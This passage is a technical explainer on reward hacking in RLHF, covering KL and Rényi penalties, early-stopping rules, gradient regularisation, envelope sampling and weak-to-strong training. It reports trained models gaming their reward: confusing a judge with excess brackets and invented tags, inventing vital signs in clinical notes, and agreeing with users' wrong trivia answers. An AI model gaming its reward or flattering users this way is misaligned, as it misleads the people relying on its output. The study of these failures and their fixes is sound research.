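Some newer methods hedge against errors in the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider every reward function within a certain distance of the learned one. They train the policy to minimise its largest regret, meaning its shortfall against the best policy for the same reward function. In practice this adds a bonus to the reward, with no explicit KL penalty. Their method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. A method that maximised the worst-case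 reward instead of minimising regret reached only 0.79. Each figure is the highest point on its curve, so a developer outside the experiment would also have to recognise the peak.

### A stopping rule for a bounded error

Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived an early-stopping rule that avoids the fall in true reward. The rule needs only a limit on how much the true reward can differ from the proxy, not the true reward itself.

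They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of that point with the list of rewards. The possible points form a region with flat sides. Training that follows the steepest increase in proxy reward moves in a straight line until it hits a side, then slides along that side in a new direction. The true reward can rise before this turn and fall after it.

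Suppose the angle between the proxy and true reward vectors is at most $\theta$. A move is certain to raise the true reward only if its angle to the proxy vector is less than $90^\circ-\theta$. Equivalently, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance must be more than

$$\lVert r\rVert\sin\theta,$$

where $\lVert r\rVert$ is the length of the proxy vector. The rule is to stop as soon as the gain falls below this level.

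For example, suppose three answers have proxy rewards 3, 2 and −5 and true rewards 2, 3 and −5, and the policy starts with equal probabilities. Training first moves probability away from the third answer, gaining 6.2 in proxy reward per unit of distance. When the third answer's probability reaches zero, the first two have probabilities of 53% and 47%. Moving further towards the first answer gains only 0.71 per unit. If the developer knows that $\theta$ is at most 15°, the threshold is 1.6, so training stops at 53% and 47%, with a true reward of 2.47. Continuing to the end would reduce the true reward to 2.

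The drawback is that the rule also stops training early when the proxy is right, leaving the developer with a reward of 2.53 when 3 was available. The developer also has to justify the assumed angle. In the example with the overrated answer C, the angle between the two reward vectors, after subtracting the average from each, is 170°. A developer who assumed 15° would have no guarantee. Using the real angle would mean not training at all, even though a little training helps. The angle calculation weights C as heavily as A and B, although the reference model almost never gives that answer.

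### Errors with heavy tails

Weakening the penalty in the example was safe up to a point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with some reward errors, a policy can get a huge proxy reward with no real improvement even under a tiny KL budget.

Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $t$ under the reference model shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ct}$ for every $c>0$. Now take a policy that behaves like the reference model with probability $1-w$, and otherwise gives one of the answers whose error exceeds $t$. Because KL divergence is convex, this policy's divergence from the reference is at most

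$$w\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

Suppose $P(X>t)=1/t^2$ for $t\ge1$. If $t$ is a million and $w=0.001$, the divergence is at most 0.028 nats, but the proxy reward rises by about 2,000. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, it changes by at most 0.001. If $w=1/\sqrt t$, the divergence approaches zero and the proxy reward approaches infinity as $t$ grows.

Other policies within a small divergence budget can't improve the true reward much either. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of $D$ nats changes the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is about 0.007 for a budget of 0.0001 nats.

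If the tail shrank like $e^{-t}$, a proxy gain of 1,000 would require a KL divergence of about 1,000 nats, so a KL limit would bound the gain. With heavy tails, the sum $Z$ in the formula for the optimum is infinite, and the penalised objective has no maximum at any $\tau$.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$,

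$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha-1}}.$$

It approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and at higher orders it charges much more for answers that have become many times more likely. The best policy within a given budget is usually proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max(r(y)-t,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

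where the budget determines the threshold $t$. With $\alpha=2$, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, where the KL optimum makes it grow exponentially.

In the three-answer example with $\alpha=2$ and $t=1$, C's reward multiplies its weight by 9, while B's reward leaves its weight unchanged. The policy answers B 99% of the time and has a true reward of 1.89, with a Rényi divergence of 2.4 nats. Under a KL penalty with $\tau=1$, C's reward would multiply its odds against B by about 3,000. But the Rényi limit doesn't correct C's reward either, and if the developer raises the limit to 7.6 nats, the true reward falls to −3.3.

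Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how far the proxy reward can rise, even for a class of heavy-tailed rewards. The limit doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

Their first experiments made the tails artificially heavy, because widely used open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised each proxy score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, but under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it mostly rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, the policy searched for meaningless strings of tokens that the reward model scored highly. An independent score again declined under the KL penalty while the target score kept rising, but this didn't happen under the Rényi penalty. In both experiments the "true"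 score came from another reward model, which could have its own errors.

### Training without the penalty

Some teams have dropped the KL penalty in large-scale reinforcement learning since 2025. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo omitted it on tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer, while the team behind Kimi kept it for stability. The penalty slows training and limits how far a model can move from its starting point. When a rule checks whether a maths answer is correct, the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit, so there is less reason to accept that limit.

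Ackermann and colleagues' results support this reasoning. They trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using two versions of the reward. One checked answers by rule, and the other used a language model to judge them. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
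| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a rule checked the answers, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and did not improve the larger one. When a judge graded them instead, training the larger model without a penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability, even though the judge had the correct answers. Models trained this way learned to confuse the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. A developer who drops the penalty because it didn't help in rule-checked training would risk the same failure after switching to a judge.

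Rules don't remove the problem entirely. On MATH, a set of harder problems, training without regularisation kept raising accuracy on the easiest fifth of question categories after step 250, but accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000.

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last row, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. This steers training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot. If the true reward varies smoothly, very different proxy scores for two similar answers suggest that at least one score is wrong, so the proxy is less trustworthy at sharp peaks. In the judged runs, the gradient grew just as the model began to exploit the judge.

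The method cannot handle errors that are broad and flat. If a reward model overrates every long answer by the same amount, the slope does not reveal the error. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could then even lead training towards the wrong region. The theory also assumes continuous actions and a notion of distance between them, which is hard to define for text.

They also tested reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If each round of training converges before the next reset, each round multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\tau}$. After $i$ rounds, the policy is the optimum for a penalty of $\tau/i$ from the original reference. In the three-answer example, five rounds at the safe setting of $\tau=5$ produce the disastrous policy for $\tau=1$.

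In experiments, though, resets often did much better than a fixed reference. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, its win rate under a gold reward model was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% without. No single penalty weight matched resets. Across four models, resets helped in three and made almost no difference in the fourth. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training in each round moves the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. In theory, resets have no advantage over a weaker penalty in the limit, so the benefit must come from the path training takes.

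The case for replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation is strongest for the judged maths problems, where the gap is large. On open-ended instructions, gradient regularisation raised a 3-billion-parameter model's win rate to 59.2%, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. But those runs stopped early based on the win rate, which was judged by the same language model that supplied the preference labels and whose preferences counted as the true reward.

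### Correcting the reward before optimising

A KL penalty limits how often the model gives an overrated answer, but it doesn't correct the answer's score. Correcting the score requires someone to label the answer. In the three-answer example, the reference model gives C only once in 10,000 answers, but the penalised optimum at $\tau=1$ gives it 41% of the time, so labelling a handful of the optimum's answers would reveal the problem.

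*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a method called envelope sampling. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the current judge's scores. For each answer, it takes the highest probability that a model would give that answer after being optimised for some reward function within that distance. These probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, and answers for expert labelling are drawn from the resulting distribution. In practice, the developer can draw answers from a model trained on the uncorrected judge and keep the less likely ones more often.

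They prove that training on the corrected reward instead of the true one causes a loss of at most $1/(2\tau)$ times the product of two quantities. The first is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution. The second measures how well that distribution covers the policies that training could produce, and envelope sampling minimises its worst-case value.

Labelling answers from the envelope instead of the reference model can save many labels. Suppose 100 different bad answers together make up 1% of the reference model's output, and each label corrects the judge only on the answer labelled. With strong enough optimisation, about 1,500 labels from the envelope would correct all 100 with 95% probability. With the same probability, 7,100 labels from the reference model would leave at least a dozen uncorrected.

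In an experiment on drafting clinical notes, the original judge rewarded complete records of vital signs, so it overrated notes that invented them. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the developers then trained on the new judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the reference model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from the envelope. Quality rose only slightly over the untrained model, from 0.651 to 0.658, so the main benefit was avoiding damage. Another language model played the expert, and the study used three random seeds.

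A second experiment used trivia questions on which the user believed a wrong answer and the judge rewarded agreement. The untrained model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising against the judge at $\tau=0.25$ raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error was still above 33% with reference samples but 2.1% with envelope samples. This test allowed only two answers per question, so the researchers could calculate everything exactly. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't verify the assumption that the judge is close to the truth. If the judge is far off on some answer, envelope samples may rarely include that answer.

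### A weaker supervisor's labels

Early stopping also matters when the supervisor is less capable than the model being trained. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

If the strong model is flexible enough and training converges completely, it learns to reproduce the weak model's labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the strong model's improvement over its supervisor as the share of the performance gap it recovers. Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 70% of questions, and the strong model would be right on 90% if trained on correct labels. The gap is 20 percentage points, so a strong model that scores 80% recovers half of it, and one that copies its supervisor recovers none.

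Strong models recovered part of the gap, though much less on training reward models than on standard language tasks. With a GPT-2-level supervisor and an extra training term that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident predictions, GPT-4 typically came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point typically recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but Burns and colleagues called this cheating because they found that point by testing against the correct labels.

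In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) later studied networks with a random first layer that training doesn't change, where the teacher has few units and the student has many. They prove that the student can outperform the teacher even when trained only on the teacher's labels, and that early stopping makes this possible.

Gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. Suppose the true pattern has size 1 and the student learns it at rate 1, while the teacher's mistakes form a pattern of size 0.5 that it learns at rate 0.01. After training for time $t$, the student's squared error is

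$$e^{-2t}+0.25\,(1-e^{-0.01t})^2.$$

The teacher's squared error is 0.25. The student's is 0.0006 at $t=5$, rises to 0.10 at $t=100$ and ends at 0.25, when the student has copied the teacher completely.

If the rates are swapped, the student's error at $t=5$ is 1.15, higher than its starting error of 1, and training to the end is best. This could happen when the supervisor's mistakes follow a simple rule, such as preferring longer answers. So early stopping filters out complicated mistakes, but it can make a simple, systematic bias worse.

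### Knowing when to stop

Choosing $\tau$, a Rényi budget or a stopping time requires some information about the true reward. This is a real objection to all these methods, since a developer who knew the true reward could train on it directly. But a developer choosing among a few trained policies needs only their average true rewards, which is much less information than the true reward of every possible answer.

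How many labels this takes depends on the size of the differences. In the three-answer example, a developer who labels 10 answers from the optimum at $\tau=1$ has a 99.5% chance of seeing C at least once. At $\tau=2$, where the true reward has already fallen below the reference model's, 100 labels miss C 43% of the time. A 95% chance of correctly ranking the best penalty, near $\tau=3.7$, against no training takes about 3,700 labels from each policy. A few labels can therefore catch a collapse, but finding the exact peak takes many more and would gain little here.

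Raters have to label the trained model's own answers, and label them correctly. If most raters prefer the worse answer, the measured reward keeps rising as the model moves towards it, so a developer who stops where measured reward is highest stops too late.
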